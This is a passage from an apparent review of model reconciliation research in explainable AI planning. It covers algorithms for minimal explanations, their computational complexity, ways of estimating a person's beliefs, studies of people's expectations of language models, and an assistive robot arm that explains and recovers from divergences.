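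The paper gives a rule of thumb that minimally complete explanations are shorter than minimally monotonic ones. This held for all four BlocksWorld problems, but the two were the same length in the other eight problems, so there the agent could protect the person from later confusion without giving a longer explanation.

Finding the monotonic explanation usually took much longer than finding the complete one. In Rover it took 2,018 to 3,801 seconds, compared with 13 to 105 for the complete explanation. In Logistics it was faster, taking about 9 to 14 seconds compared with 71 to 100. The reverse search could stop early there because almost any omission broke the plan, while the forward search had to try nearly every combination before it reached a set of four or five differences. On BlocksWorld problems with ten mismatches, the rule for ignoring unsafe omissions reduced the number of models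 examined from a possible 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

The forward search slowed sharply as the number of mismatches grew. On one BlocksWorld problem it took 18.2 seconds with three mismatches, 109.4 with five, 600.1 with seven and 6,849.9, or almost two hours, with ten. Over that range the number of possible models increased 128-fold and the search time about 376-fold. On another problem the time rose only from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds, so the number of mismatches alone does not determine the search time. Trying relevant corrections first cut search times by 29% to 66% in BlocksWorld but made little difference in the other two domains.

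Most of the effort goes into testing whether the plan is optimal, since each test means solving a planning problem. The researchers therefore tried replacing it with three cheaper checks:

- The plan must work in the updated model.
- Either the plan must have become cheaper than it was in the person's original model, or the plan the person expected must no longer work.
- Every action in the plan must bring about something that a later action or the goal needs.

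For Fetch, these checks accept exactly the four complete sets in the table. But they don't compare the plan with every alternative, so they can accept a set after which a third plan looks better. This happened in two Logistics problems, where the quick method returned three corrections although the smallest complete explanation had five. Its explanations were shorter only because they were incomplete, although the paper presents the quick method's results as close to the exact ones.

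### How hard the problem is

Five years later, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) gave the first proof of how hard the basic problem is, in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*. They note that some explanation always exists, because the agent can state the full model difference, which is easy to list. The hard question is whether there is an explanation with a given number of corrections, k.

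Many difficult problems belong to a class called NP, in which a computer can quickly verify a correct answer, such as a completed sudoku. An explanation appears harder to verify. Given a set of three corrections, the computer still has to make sure that no shorter plan exists in the updated model, which may mean ruling out an enormous number of action sequences. The question has the form "is there a set of k corrections such that every shorter sequence of actions fails?" Questions that combine "there is" and "for every" in this way belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. The 2022 paper proves that finding an explanation of size k is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it.

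The proof of hardness starts from a standard problem in logic, which is to decide whether one set of true-or-false variables, X, can take values that make a formula true whatever the values of a second set, Y. The paper turns any such problem into a pair of planning models that differ only in their starting facts. The choice of corrections sets the values of X, and the actions available in the plan can set any values for Y. A shorter plan exists exactly when some values of Y make the formula false. A fast method for finding explanations would therefore also solve every problem of this kind quickly.

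Planning is generally harder than explaining. Deciding whether a problem has a plan is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains Σ₂ᵖ and is probably larger. An explainer starts with a finished plan, which limits how long the competing plans can be. With a similar limit on length, planning drops to NP, and explaining becomes the harder problem. These comparisons assume that the classes are different, which nobody has proved. They also concern the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

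### Using logic to rule out many sets at once

In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020) translate both models into sets of logical statements. The agent's set implies a conclusion that the person's set does not, and they look for the fewest statements to add to the person's set so that the conclusion follows. For example, if the agent has to explain why a ten-action plan is the shortest possible, the conclusion is that no plan with fewer than ten actions reaches the goal.

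Their method learns from each failure. In their small example, the agent's model contains five statements: either a or b is true; b implies c; c is false; b implies d; and d is false. The person knows that c is false and one irrelevant fact. The agent has to show them that a is true, which follows from its five statements.

1. The program first tries adding nothing, and a does not follow. It then works out that even if the agent stated everything except "b implies c" and "b implies d", a still would not follow. Any successful explanation must therefore include at least one of these two statements.
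2. It tries "b implies c" alone, which also fails. This time it finds that a cannot follow without "a or b is true", so every explanation must include that statement.
3. It tries both. The person already knows that c is false, so b must be false, and a must be true.

At each stage the program picks the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest set that includes at least one statement from every list it has compiled. The agent could also argue by way of d, but this person would then need three statements, because they don't yet know that d is false. Someone who knew about d but not c would get a shorter explanation by way of d.

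Vasileiou and colleagues compared their method with the 2017 search on twelve problems from the same three domains. The two methods took similar times when the person's model lacked one precondition or one effect per action. When it lacked several preconditions and effects per action, the 2017 search finished none of the twelve problems within 25 minutes, while the new method took between 0.2 and 136.5 seconds. On one BlocksWorld problem of intermediate difficulty, however, the new method took 125 seconds and the 2017 search took 9.5.

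According to the 2022 complexity paper, the two programs solve slightly different problems. The logic-based method mainly adds statements, and removes some of the person's beliefs only if they contradict what the agent knows. Suppose the person wrongly believes that an action outside the plan has an extra effect that would create a shortcut. That belief may not produce a contradiction, so the program may never remove it, and the shortcut will still look better than the plan. This matters because people would naturally question a robot's route if they believed in a shortcut that doesn't exist.

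The complexity paper also criticises the method for first making the plan possible in the person's model and only then showing that it is the best, because the first step can affect the second. If the person thinks a precondition is unmet, the agent might explain that the action has no such precondition, or that an earlier action satisfies it. Either explanation makes the plan possible, but learning about the earlier action's effect might also make a shorter plan seem possible, which the agent would have to rule out with further corrections.

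*A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer decide what "smallest" means. The program can count all the statements in an argument, only those that are new to the person, or the basic terms the statements contain. These counts can favour different explanations. For example, counting only new statements favours an argument with five simple steps, one of them new, over a three-step argument with two new steps, but someone who has forgotten the familiar steps might find the shorter argument easier.

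### Explanation as a contest

*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) converts the search for an explanation into a Stackelberg planning problem, which existing planning programs can solve. In such a problem, a leader acts first and tries to prevent a follower from reaching a goal. Here, the leader chooses k corrections to the person's model, then carries out the agent's plan in the corrected model. The follower reaches its goal by showing that the plan failed or by finding a shorter one. If the follower cannot do either, the corrections are a complete explanation.

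To do this, the paper represents every mismatch as a difference in the starting situation. For example, "moving requires a tucked arm" becomes a switch that starts on in the robot's model and off in the person's, and the precondition applies only when the switch is on. A correction about how an action works then has the same form as a correction to a map.

The paper also tests FOND planning, in which actions have unpredictable outcomes and a solution must succeed whatever happens. It uses these unpredictable outcomes to go through every sequence of actions shorter than the agent's plan.

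The researchers tested four methods on 100 problems from four domains: the Stackelberg and FOND conversions, the hitting-set method, and a plain search by size. They made each problem by randomly changing five facts in the starting situation, and set a 30-minute limit. The Stackelberg conversion and the plain search solved all 100 problems, the hitting-set method solved 70, and the FOND conversion solved 18. The hitting-set method was fastest on every group of BlocksWorld problems but solved none of the largest problems in two other domains, which had hundreds or thousands of possible actions.

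The plain search had the best average time in 10 of the 20 groups of problems, even though the paper begins by calling existing methods "woefully inadequate". The researchers suggest that it did well because the explanations were short, averaging between 1 and 3.6 corrections. This is plausible because the search tries smaller sets first and stops as soon as it finds an answer. With 30 mismatches there are over a billion possible sets of corrections, but only 466 have two members or fewer. The almost two-hour search of 2017 is therefore a poor guide to cases in which a person has many false beliefs but only one or two of them matter. However, the new tests never included more than five mismatches, so they don't show how well any of the methods would work when a person has many false beliefs.

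### Tasks in which quantities change continuously

So far each action has happened in a single step. Many real tasks also involve quantities that change continuously, such as a robot's battery charge or the water level in a tank. Researchers call systems that combine both kinds of change hybrid systems. The 2022 framework by Vasileiou and colleagues covers them with a form of logic that includes arithmetic, which can express how long an action lasts or how fast a tank fills.

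Hybrid systems make it much harder to show that a plan is the best. No program can decide in every case whether a hybrid planning problem has a plan, and Vasileiou and colleagues knew of no general planner that finds the best one. The plan with the fewest steps also may not be the fastest. For example, a car that has to travel a certain distance and stop can accelerate once and brake once, but it will arrive sooner if it accelerates repeatedly until halfway and then brakes repeatedly. An agent may therefore be able to explain that its plan works but not prove that it is optimal.

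*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) deals with a different source of surprise, in which the person expects a plan and the agent reports that there isn't one. The work, which Sarwar first published with Rajarshi Ray and Ansuman Banerjee in 2023, uses the example of a warehouse robot that has to carry a box across a grid of cells. The robot starts with 10 units of charge and uses 2 in each ordinary cell. The most direct route crosses six cells and would take 12 units, so the robot has to stop at a charging station. The person knows this but doesn't know that an obstacle blocks one cell on the way to the station, or that spilled oil makes the robot use 4 units per cell in another area.

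The agent has to rule out every route that the person believes in, up to a fixed number of steps. It takes the routes one at a time:

1. It ignores the battery and checks whether the route exists on its own map. If an obstacle is in the way, it reports the first impossible move and removes that move from the person's map, which eliminates every other route that depends on it.
2. If the route exists on both maps, the agent checks whether the battery would last according to the person's own beliefs. If not, there is nothing to explain, because the person would reject the route too.
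3. If the person would accept the route, the agent checks it using the true rates of battery use. When the route fails, the agent looks for a small group of conditions that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. In the warehouse, this group points to the oil.

The second check means the agent doesn't have to explain why routes fail if nobody would expect it to take them. It eliminated about 44% of the routes in the warehouse and 72% in a second test, which involved monitoring a water level. Explaining why a single route failed took 0.2 seconds on average, but working through all of them took about 23 minutes.

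Sarwar's method keeps the explanation of each route small but does not minimise the whole explanation. If a route runs into two obstacles, the agent reports whichever comes first, even if the other blocks many more of the routes the person has in mind. The person could hear about several obstacles when one would have been enough. To find the smallest set, the agent would have to compare the routes before reporting anything, as the hitting-set method does with its lists of statements.

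## Estimating what the person believes

The algorithms for choosing corrections take the person's model as an input, but in practice the agent has only an estimate of it, based on what it has already told the person, how they have behaved and what people in their position usually know. If the estimate is wrong, the agent may explain something the person already knows or leave out something they need to hear.

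### A redundant explanation and a missing one

The Fetch robot can make both mistakes. Its operator may not know that (a) moving requires a tucked arm, (b) moving requires a crouch, or (c) tucking also makes the robot crouch.

Suppose the robot estimates that the operator knows none of them. The smallest sufficient explanation is then (a). If the operator already knows (a), the plan made sense to them from the start and the explanation was unnecessary. If the robot wrongly assumes that the operator knows (a), it will say nothing, and the operator will see a movement that looks pointless.

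Underestimating what a person knows can also lead to an incomplete explanation. Suppose the operator has read half the manual and knows (b) but not (a) or (c). The robot, still assuming that they know nothing, states only (a). That would be enough for an operator who knew nothing, but this one also needs (c) and still thinks the plan is impossible.

Redundant explanations waste time, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that they can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot. But the person can point out that they already knew. A missing explanation is harder to detect, because people often fail to ask for one even when a plan should puzzle them.

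### Treating the estimate as a set of models

Sreedharan and colleagues address this problem by marking the doubtful features of the estimate as possible. Each one may or may not be in the person's model, so k doubtful features give 2^k possible models, or 1,024 when k is ten.

Each feature can also have a probability p of being in the person's model. The probability of a model is then the product of p for every doubtful feature it contains and 1 − p for every one it lacks. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works. Suppose the robot assigns a 20% probability to the operator knowing (b) and zero to their knowing (a) or (c). Stating (a) then has a robustness of 0.8. Stating (a) and (c) has a robustness of 1, so it is a conformant explanation, one that works in every possible model.

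Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the beliefs are independent, which is often wrong. Someone who learned about the crouch from the manual probably read about the tuck on the same page.

If the robot is unsure about all three facts, there are eight possible models, and the smallest conformant explanations are {a, c} and {b, c}, which are also the two minimally monotonic explanations. The definitions guarantee this match, because an explanation that remains valid whatever true facts the person might learn later also remains valid whatever true facts they might already know. An agent that doesn't know which mismatches the person is already aware of should therefore look for a monotonic explanation. Both kinds of explanation can still fail if the person holds a false belief that the agent never listed as possible.

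Testing an explanation in every possible model would soon take too long, but two of the models are enough:

- The most permissive model includes every doubtful feature that would make the task easier, such as an open corridor or a helpful effect, and none that would make it harder.
- The strictest model does the reverse.

If the agent's plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the strict one, it is optimal in every possible model. This is because any rival plan that works in one of the possible models also works in the permissive model, where it is no better than the agent's plan. Checking that the plan works in the strict model is quick, because the program only has to simulate it once.

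When (b) is in doubt, the permissive model of the Fetch robot has no crouch requirement, and stating (a) makes the plan optimal in that model. The strict model includes the requirement, and the plan still fails in that model because nothing lowers the torso. Adding (c) makes the plan work in both models.

Sreedharan and colleagues compared this method with a separate search for each possible model:

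| Possible models | Separate searches (seconds) | One conformant search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.95 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 41.71 | 37.01 |
| 8 | 195.81 | 117.26 |
| 16 | 936.30 | 291.88 |

With 16 models, the conformant search took less than a third of the time that separate searches took. It also solves a harder problem, since separate searches may produce explanations that contradict one another or work for only one version of the person. But 16 models represent just four doubtful features, and the search took nearly five minutes.

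### Asking first, or guessing and checking

A conformant explanation usually includes things the person already knows. In one version of the rescue example, the robot is unsure about four features of the commander's model, and its conformant explanation contains three statements: the robot cannot use its hands, clearing rubble requires hands, and a certain path is not clear. The commander already knew that clearing rubble requires hands.

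The robot can avoid this by asking. A conditional explanation is a plan for a short conversation in which the agent asks about doubtful features and explains only what the answers show to be necessary. For example, the robot asks whether the commander is aware that a path has collapsed. She says yes, so the robot's plan is optimal in every model that remains possible, and it has nothing to explain. If she hadn't known about the collapse, the robot would have revealed it by asking this question. To find out what she believes without changing it, the robot would have to ask whether the path is open.

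The program plans these conversations by searching a tree in which each question leads to two branches, one for each answer. An ordinary search of this kind adds up the questions and statements in both branches, which discourages questions. Suppose the conformant explanation has three statements, and one question might make them all unnecessary. The search counts one for the question, zero for the statements after a helpful answer and three for those after an unhelpful one. The total is four, which is more than the three statements needed without the question, so the plan leaves the question out.

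Sreedharan and colleagues therefore multiply the length of the longer branch by a discount, γ. They used 0.4 in their tests, which would reduce the total here to 1 + 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, so the robot would ask. However, a fixed discount does not depend on how likely each answer is. In this example, asking shortens the average conversation only if the chance of the helpful answer is above one in three. The estimate can already hold probabilities for the doubtful features, so the agent could use those instead.

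In a third method, the anytime explanation, the program follows one line of search, assuming an answer to each doubtful point as it arises, until it finds an explanation that works under those assumptions. It then asks the person whether the assumptions are right. If they are, it gives the explanation; otherwise, it discards everything that conflicts with the person's answers and keeps searching. This produces a first explanation quickly but doesn't guarantee a short one.

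### Does asking shorten explanations?

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the three methods on ten problems in each of the BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover domains. They created each person's model by deleting five random features from the agent's, then marked three features of the estimate as doubtful. A program answered the agent's questions by consulting the person's true model. Added up over the 30 problems, the results are:

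| Method | Questions | Statements | Total | Time per problem (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 0 | 112 | 112 | 1.6–1,748 |
| Conditional | 49 | 89 | 138 | 8.6–1,783 |
| Anytime (first solution) | 60 | 81 | 141 | 5.1–29.4 |

The researchers conclude that conditional explanations are shorter than conformant ones "whenever possible". This is right if only statements are counted, since the conditional explanation had fewer in 17 problems and never had more. But the researchers also measure the burden on the person by adding questions and statements together, and by that measure asking usually increased the burden. The total was higher than for the conformant explanation in 19 problems, equal in seven and lower in four. In two of those four, the program asked no questions, so asking cannot explain the lower total.

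Overall, the program asked 49 questions to save 23 statements. This is worthwhile only if answering a question takes less than about half the effort of absorbing a statement. It might, since a yes or no is quick, but it might take more because people have to stop and work out what they believe.

The anytime method did better than one would expect from its description. It gave fewer statements than the conditional method and never needed more than 30 seconds, although its conversations were slightly longer in total. On the hardest Logistics problem it took 21 seconds, while the other methods each took about half an hour. But it was erratic, and on one BlocksWorld problem it made nine statements when two were enough.

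The test conditions favored all three methods, because the person's true model was always one of the eight possibilities and every answer was correct. A real commander may misremember what she believed, or hold a false belief that nobody thought to list.

### Several listeners at once

An agent explaining itself to several people faces much the same problem as an agent that is unsure what one person believes. Sreedharan and colleagues combine the listeners' models into a single estimate, treating features found in every model as known and features found in only some as possible. A conformant explanation for that estimate then works for every listener.

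In their example, the rescue robot has to collect tools from a teammate inside the building before it surveys a room. The commander outside thinks that one blocked path is open and that one open path is blocked. The teammate makes both mistakes and also thinks that a third path, near the room, is blocked. The commander and the teammate expect different meeting places, and the robot plans to use neither. It corrects all three errors in one message to both of them, although the commander already knows that the third path is open. It could instead send two corrections to the commander and three to the teammate. The commander would then receive one less correction, but the robot would have to compute and deliver two explanations.

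Combining the models can also make the explanation longer than anyone needs. Suppose one Fetch operator knows (b) and (c), while another knows none of the three facts. Stating (a) is enough for both. But the combined estimate separately marks (b) and (c) as possible, so it also covers an imaginary operator who knows (b) but not (c). For that operator, the robot has to state (c) as well. With only a few listeners, testing each candidate explanation against their actual models would be better.

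### A coarser model

A person with no false beliefs about a task may still be puzzled because their model leaves out a whole kind of fact. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an extension for such cases that treats the person's model as the agent's model with certain kinds of fact removed throughout. These simplified models form a lattice ordered by how much they leave out, with the full model at one end and the least detailed at the other.

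Suppose a hospital delivery robot's model covers battery charge, door locks and lift bookings. The operator's model may include or omit each of these, which gives a lattice of eight possible models. When the robot makes a detour to a charger, the operator asks why it didn't go straight down the corridor. This expected route is the operator's foil. It fails in the robot's model because the battery would run out, but the operator thinks it would work. The operator's model must therefore lack battery charge, which rules out half of the lattice and gives the robot a rough estimate of how detailed the operator's model is.

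The robot doesn't need to know whether the operator has thought about locks or lifts. Adding detail to a simplified model can rule out plans but never make new ones possible, so once the robot has explained about the battery, the direct route fails in all four remaining models.

This reasoning holds only if the operator's model is incomplete but otherwise accurate. If they also believe in a charger that doesn't exist, the robot has to correct that too. Introducing a new kind of fact also usually takes more than one correction. To understand why the direct route fails, someone who has never considered the battery needs to know how much charge it holds, how fast the robot uses it and where the chargers are.

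### Asking people about their models

Researchers who study how people use computers have long tried to draw out the beliefs that planning researchers mostly simulate. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a conference workshop, sort the methods into four groups:

- interviews and open questions, led by the researcher;
- thinking aloud, or teaching the system to someone else, led by the participant;
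- comprehension scales and tests in which people predict what the system will do;
- drawing and card sorting.

Each method of eliciting a person's mental model assumes something different about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. In model reconciliation, prediction tests can settle whether a person holds a particular belief, which an agent needs to know to remove a doubtful feature from its estimate of the person's model. Open interviews and drawings are better at revealing beliefs that nobody thought to test for.

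Sanchez and colleagues give an example of a belief that a developer could easily overlook. Programmers keep files out of a shared code repository by listing them in a file called .gitignore. A user may assume that an AI coding agent cannot read the listed files, and so unknowingly send passwords to an outside company. Nothing the agent does looks odd to the user, so the user has no reason to ask for an explanation, and the agent would have to anticipate the mistake.

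A person's understanding of how a system works may also be a poor guide to how they will use it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people one of two videos about an AI writing assistant. One video covered only how to use it, and the other also covered how it worked. The participants then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which sometimes made suggestions with deliberate language errors. Those who had learned how it worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suggest that understanding the system made them trust it too much. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, testing whether people knew how the assistant worked would not have revealed how often they thought it made mistakes, which was the belief that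 mattered here.

### Can language models do the estimating?

An agent built on a language model could try to infer a person's beliefs from the conversation. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected data for testing this. Twenty-five pairs of people did a map task by text message, in which a guide could see a route and a follower had to draw it on a map that showed only landmarks. The pairs paused three times to record what they thought the team was trying to do, what their partner intended and what they themselves were doing. Afterwards, they reviewed screenshots of every action and answered the same questions for each, using their earlier recordings as a reminder. This produced 2,987 annotated actions.

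Chen and colleagues then gave language models the history of a session, including the participant's earlier annotations, and asked for the next one. Four models without special training, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored as follows:

| What the model had to predict | Followers | Guides |
|---|---|---|
| View of the team's goal | 64–75% | 35–56% |
| View of the partner's intent | 67–76% | 34–58% |
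| Own reasoning | 52–60% | 23–32% |

People's private reasoning was the hardest to predict, particularly for guides, who did much of their planning without writing it down. Even the better scores are modest, since a program that always answered that the partner had understood and was aligned would have come close to the models' scores for followers. Participants in the test sessions gave that answer about 65% of the time on average. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on other sessions did better with followers, scoring 84% on the partner's intent and 65–70% on their own reasoning, but it did no better than the others with guides.

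The dataset also differs from what model reconciliation needs in two ways. The participants worked with other people rather than with an AI system, and the annotations record whether someone felt there was a misunderstanding, but not which feature of the map it concerned.

Language models also struggle to list what a user wants from them. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) compared models' predictions with the expectations users had expressed, an average of 2.91 each. The strongest model anticipated only about 40% of these expectations, even when its predictions far outnumbered them. Models were better at anticipating expectations about organisation and presentation than about practical constraints or compliance with rules. If beliefs about an agent are as hard to list, the person's true model will often be missing from the agent's set of possibilities,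 and a conformant explanation would no longer be guaranteed to work for that person.

### What people expect of language models

When the agent is a language model, it can start from research on people's typical misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. They made 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

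For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a program could learn. The program predicted that people would revise their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted the changes better than GPT-4 did, but BERT was trained on thousands of examples and GPT-4 was given only ten.

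The way people generalise about a model's abilities can make a stronger model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. People will correctly use the first only for arithmetic, but they will trust the second with all mathematics, including the basic calculus it gets wrong. In tests of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a user needed to be only more than 50% confident before relying on an answer, and worst when the user needed to be 99% confident. The scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the reversal is slight, and the models are now old. But the same problem can affect any model whose abilities are uneven in ways that people don't expect.

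Other studies suggest where those expectations come from. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own and expect an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which errors on tasks described as easy lowered people's estimates of accuracy more than errors on hard ones. This reaction would make sense if the same tasks were hard for people and machines.

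A model's explanations can widen the gap between what it knows and what people think it knows. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge from a model's explanation whether its answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the three models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

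Steyvers and colleagues also tested explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they selected the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements came closer to the truth. These few words helped where a long justification had made no difference or made the judgements worse. The researchers obtained this result by filtering answers they had already collected, so it is not yet known how well this works when a model chooses its own wording.

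People also expect AI systems to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice. Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

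He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average person's choice) + r × (AI's departure from that average).

Here ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much of the AI's actual difference from human choices they anticipate. Someone who predicts accurately has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose a cautious user would invest £20 of £100, the average person would invest £50 and the AI invests £80. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.2, the user expects the AI to invest 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × (80 − 50) = £44, so £80 will surprise them. An AI that had seen the user's past choices could predict this surprise before acting and tell the user that it takes more risk than they would.

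## Finding the mismatch from the person's question

An agent can avoid much of this estimating by waiting for the person to ask. Someone who asks a robot "Why can't you pick up the greenish cup?" reveals that they think there is such a cup nearby and that the robot should be able to pick it up. The robot can check both assumptions against its own model without knowing what else the person believes.

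### A robot that starts from the question

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the German Aerospace Center. The system runs on a wheelchair with a robotic arm, designed for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and when it comes near an object, the robot offers to complete an action, such as grasping. If the robot doesn't offer the action the user wants, the user can ask why.

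The robot answers from three models of its own:

- The object database lists the types of object it knows.
- The world model lists the particular objects it has located around it.
- The action model gives the preconditions and effects of each action. From these the robot works out which actions are available now, which are blocked, and what is blocking them.

Besch and colleagues call mismatches "divergences". A divergence can concern an object or an action, and it can concern the robot's general knowledge or the current scene, which gives four kinds. They add a fifth, the false divergence, for questions about something the robot can in fact do:

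| Kind | What the person assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object, in general | The robot knows this type of object | It has never heard of pineapples |
| Object, in this scene | The robot has located this object | It knows about purple mugs but hasn't located one here |
| Action, in general | The robot can do this with such objects | Nobody has trained it to cut apples |
| Action, in this scene | The robot can do this now | It can't pour, because it doesn't register that it is holding the thermos |
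| False divergence | The robot can't do this | It can pick up the apple |

Besch and colleagues say that the two models agree in the last case. Strictly, they still differ, because the person thinks the robot can't do something that it can do according to its own model.

To find out which kind lies behind a question, a language model picks out the action, the object and any adjectives. It then searches the robot's models in four steps and stops as soon as it has an explanation:

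1. It looks for the object in the object database. If nothing matches, the robot explains that it doesn't know this type of object.
2. It looks for the action among those available now. If the action is there, the robot replies that it can do it.
3. It looks for the object in the world model. If the object is missing, the robot explains that it hasn't located it.
4. It looks for the action among the blocked ones. If the action is there, the robot states the unmet precondition. If not, the robot explains that nobody has trained it to do this.

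The language model matches "greenish cup" to a database entry called "green_mug", so the robot recognizes the type of object. It can't grasp a green mug at the moment, and there is none in its world model, so it explains that it hasn't located the cup. A program that searched for the exact words "greenish cup" would have found no match and wrongly reported that the object was unknown.

The search can give wrong or incomplete answers. The last answer in step 4 is a default, so if the language model fails to recognise an action under its internal name, the robot will say it can't do something it can. Because the search stops at the first explanation, it can also miss a second obstacle. If the robot hasn't located the cup and its gripper is also full, the user will hear only about the cup and will have to ask again.

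The system also limits its explanations to why a single action is unavailable, a narrower question than most planning research addresses. This suits a robot that takes one action at a time under the user's guidance. Besch and colleagues leave for future work the question of why a whole plan is the best one.

### How often the answers were right

In a demonstration on the real robot, the system correctly answered all the experimenters' questions, including one of each kind. Besch and colleagues then used a simulated copy of the robot to test it on 40 episodes, each with a photograph, a matching world model and a user's question. They ran each episode three times:

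| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot hasn't located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain an unmet precondition | 11 | 78.79% |
| The same, with a dictionary of odd internal names | 11 | 92.42% |
| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.12% |

Most of the errors about preconditions seemed to come from the names in the robot's database. It listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the accuracy by only four or five answers out of 33, and the researchers tested it on the same failed episodes that gave them the idea.

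For comparison, the researchers gave the photograph and some general information about the robot, but none of the robot's models, to a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. It did worse on every task. One would expect this, because a photograph can show a cup on the table but not that the robot has failed to detect it.

None of the 40 test episodes was designed to test unknown objects, untrained actions or false divergences. One of the researchers and the language model that ran the system graded the answers. They agreed closely, but neither was independent. In an early trial, the language model inferred from a green apple in the scene that the robot had located a greenish mug. There was no user study, so nobody yet knows whether the people who need such a robot would find its answers helpful.

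### Who is wrong?

Model reconciliation normally brings the person's model closer to the agent's. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) list among the method's implicit assumptions that the agent's model is true and that whatever contradicts it in the person's model is false. They find this reasonable because the agent is explaining and takes its own model to be correct. But that only shows why the explanation starts from the agent's model. If a robot doesn't bring a cup because its camera missed it, and the user can see the cup, an honest explanation tells the user what went wrong but doesn't correct the robot's model, so the robot still won't bring the cup.

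Besch and colleagues therefore add a recovery step, in which the user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If the robot says it can't open a microwave because it is already open, the user can reply that it is closed. The language model then finds the matching fact in the world model and overwrites it, and the robot rechecks which actions are available.

Recovering a missing object takes longer:

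1. A vision-language model looks for the object in the robot's camera image.
2. If it finds the object, it suggests how to move the wheelchair to get a better view, so that the robot's ordinary perception can detect it.
3. If it doesn't find the object, or if moving doesn't help, the language model adds the object to the world model anyway. The user then steers the arm towards it to show the robot where it is.

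The user can correct only what the robot believes about the current scene. Teaching it a new type of object or a new skill usually takes an expert.

This system defers to the user when they disagree, which is sensible if the user is sitting in front of the cup. But users can be wrong too. A user who wrongly insists that there is a cup will find out when they try to steer the arm to it, but there is no such check on preconditions. If the user wrongly thinks the arm is holding the thermos, the robot will accept this and may try to pour from an empty gripper.

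Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives a formal account of explanations in which the person corrects the agent. It uses logic to separate what is true from what the agent knows, and lets the user's knowledge stand in for the truth. In one example, a robot has to break an object that isn't fragile. Rapid cooling would make the object fragile, but this works only on metal, and the robot doesn't know that the object is metal. The correction depends on what the robot believes:

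- If the robot has no idea what the object is made of, the user has to add the cooling step to its plan and tell it that the object is metal.
- If the robot knows only that either this object or another one is metal, which is true but too weak to act on, the same correction is enough.
- If the robot believes that the object is not metal, it also has to give up that belief.

In each case the explanation is the smallest change that lets the robot reach its goal and know that it has done so. This resembles the minimally complete explanation, except that the person and the agent swap roles.

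Belle's account also shows that the user doesn't have to supply the fact. Suppose the robot drops a glass object and it breaks, but the robot knows neither that the object was glass nor that it broke. The user can tell the robot that the object is glass, or add a step to the plan in which the robot checks for itself before dropping it. The wheelchair robot has a similar choice between moving for a better view and taking the user's word. Checking is safer because the evidence doesn't depend on the user being right, but it takes time and won't help if the robot's perception is at fault.

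### Corrections in both directions

Belle reverses the usual assumption about who is right. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops it and assumes that the person and the robot each know only part of what matters for a shared task, such as hosting a dinner party. The person can interrupt at any time to start a conversation, and the robot starts one when the person does something it didn't expect. If the robot expects six places at the table and the person lays eight, it describes what it expected and what it saw, and asks the person to explain.

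A language model then infers from the person's words whether the robot or the person lacks a fact, and what that fact is. If the robot lacks it, the robot updates its model and says what it changed. If the person lacks it, the robot tells them. Either way, the person then has to restate what the robot told them, which gives the robot a chance to catch a misunderstanding.

The aim is to find the explanations, from either side, that make this total as small as possible:

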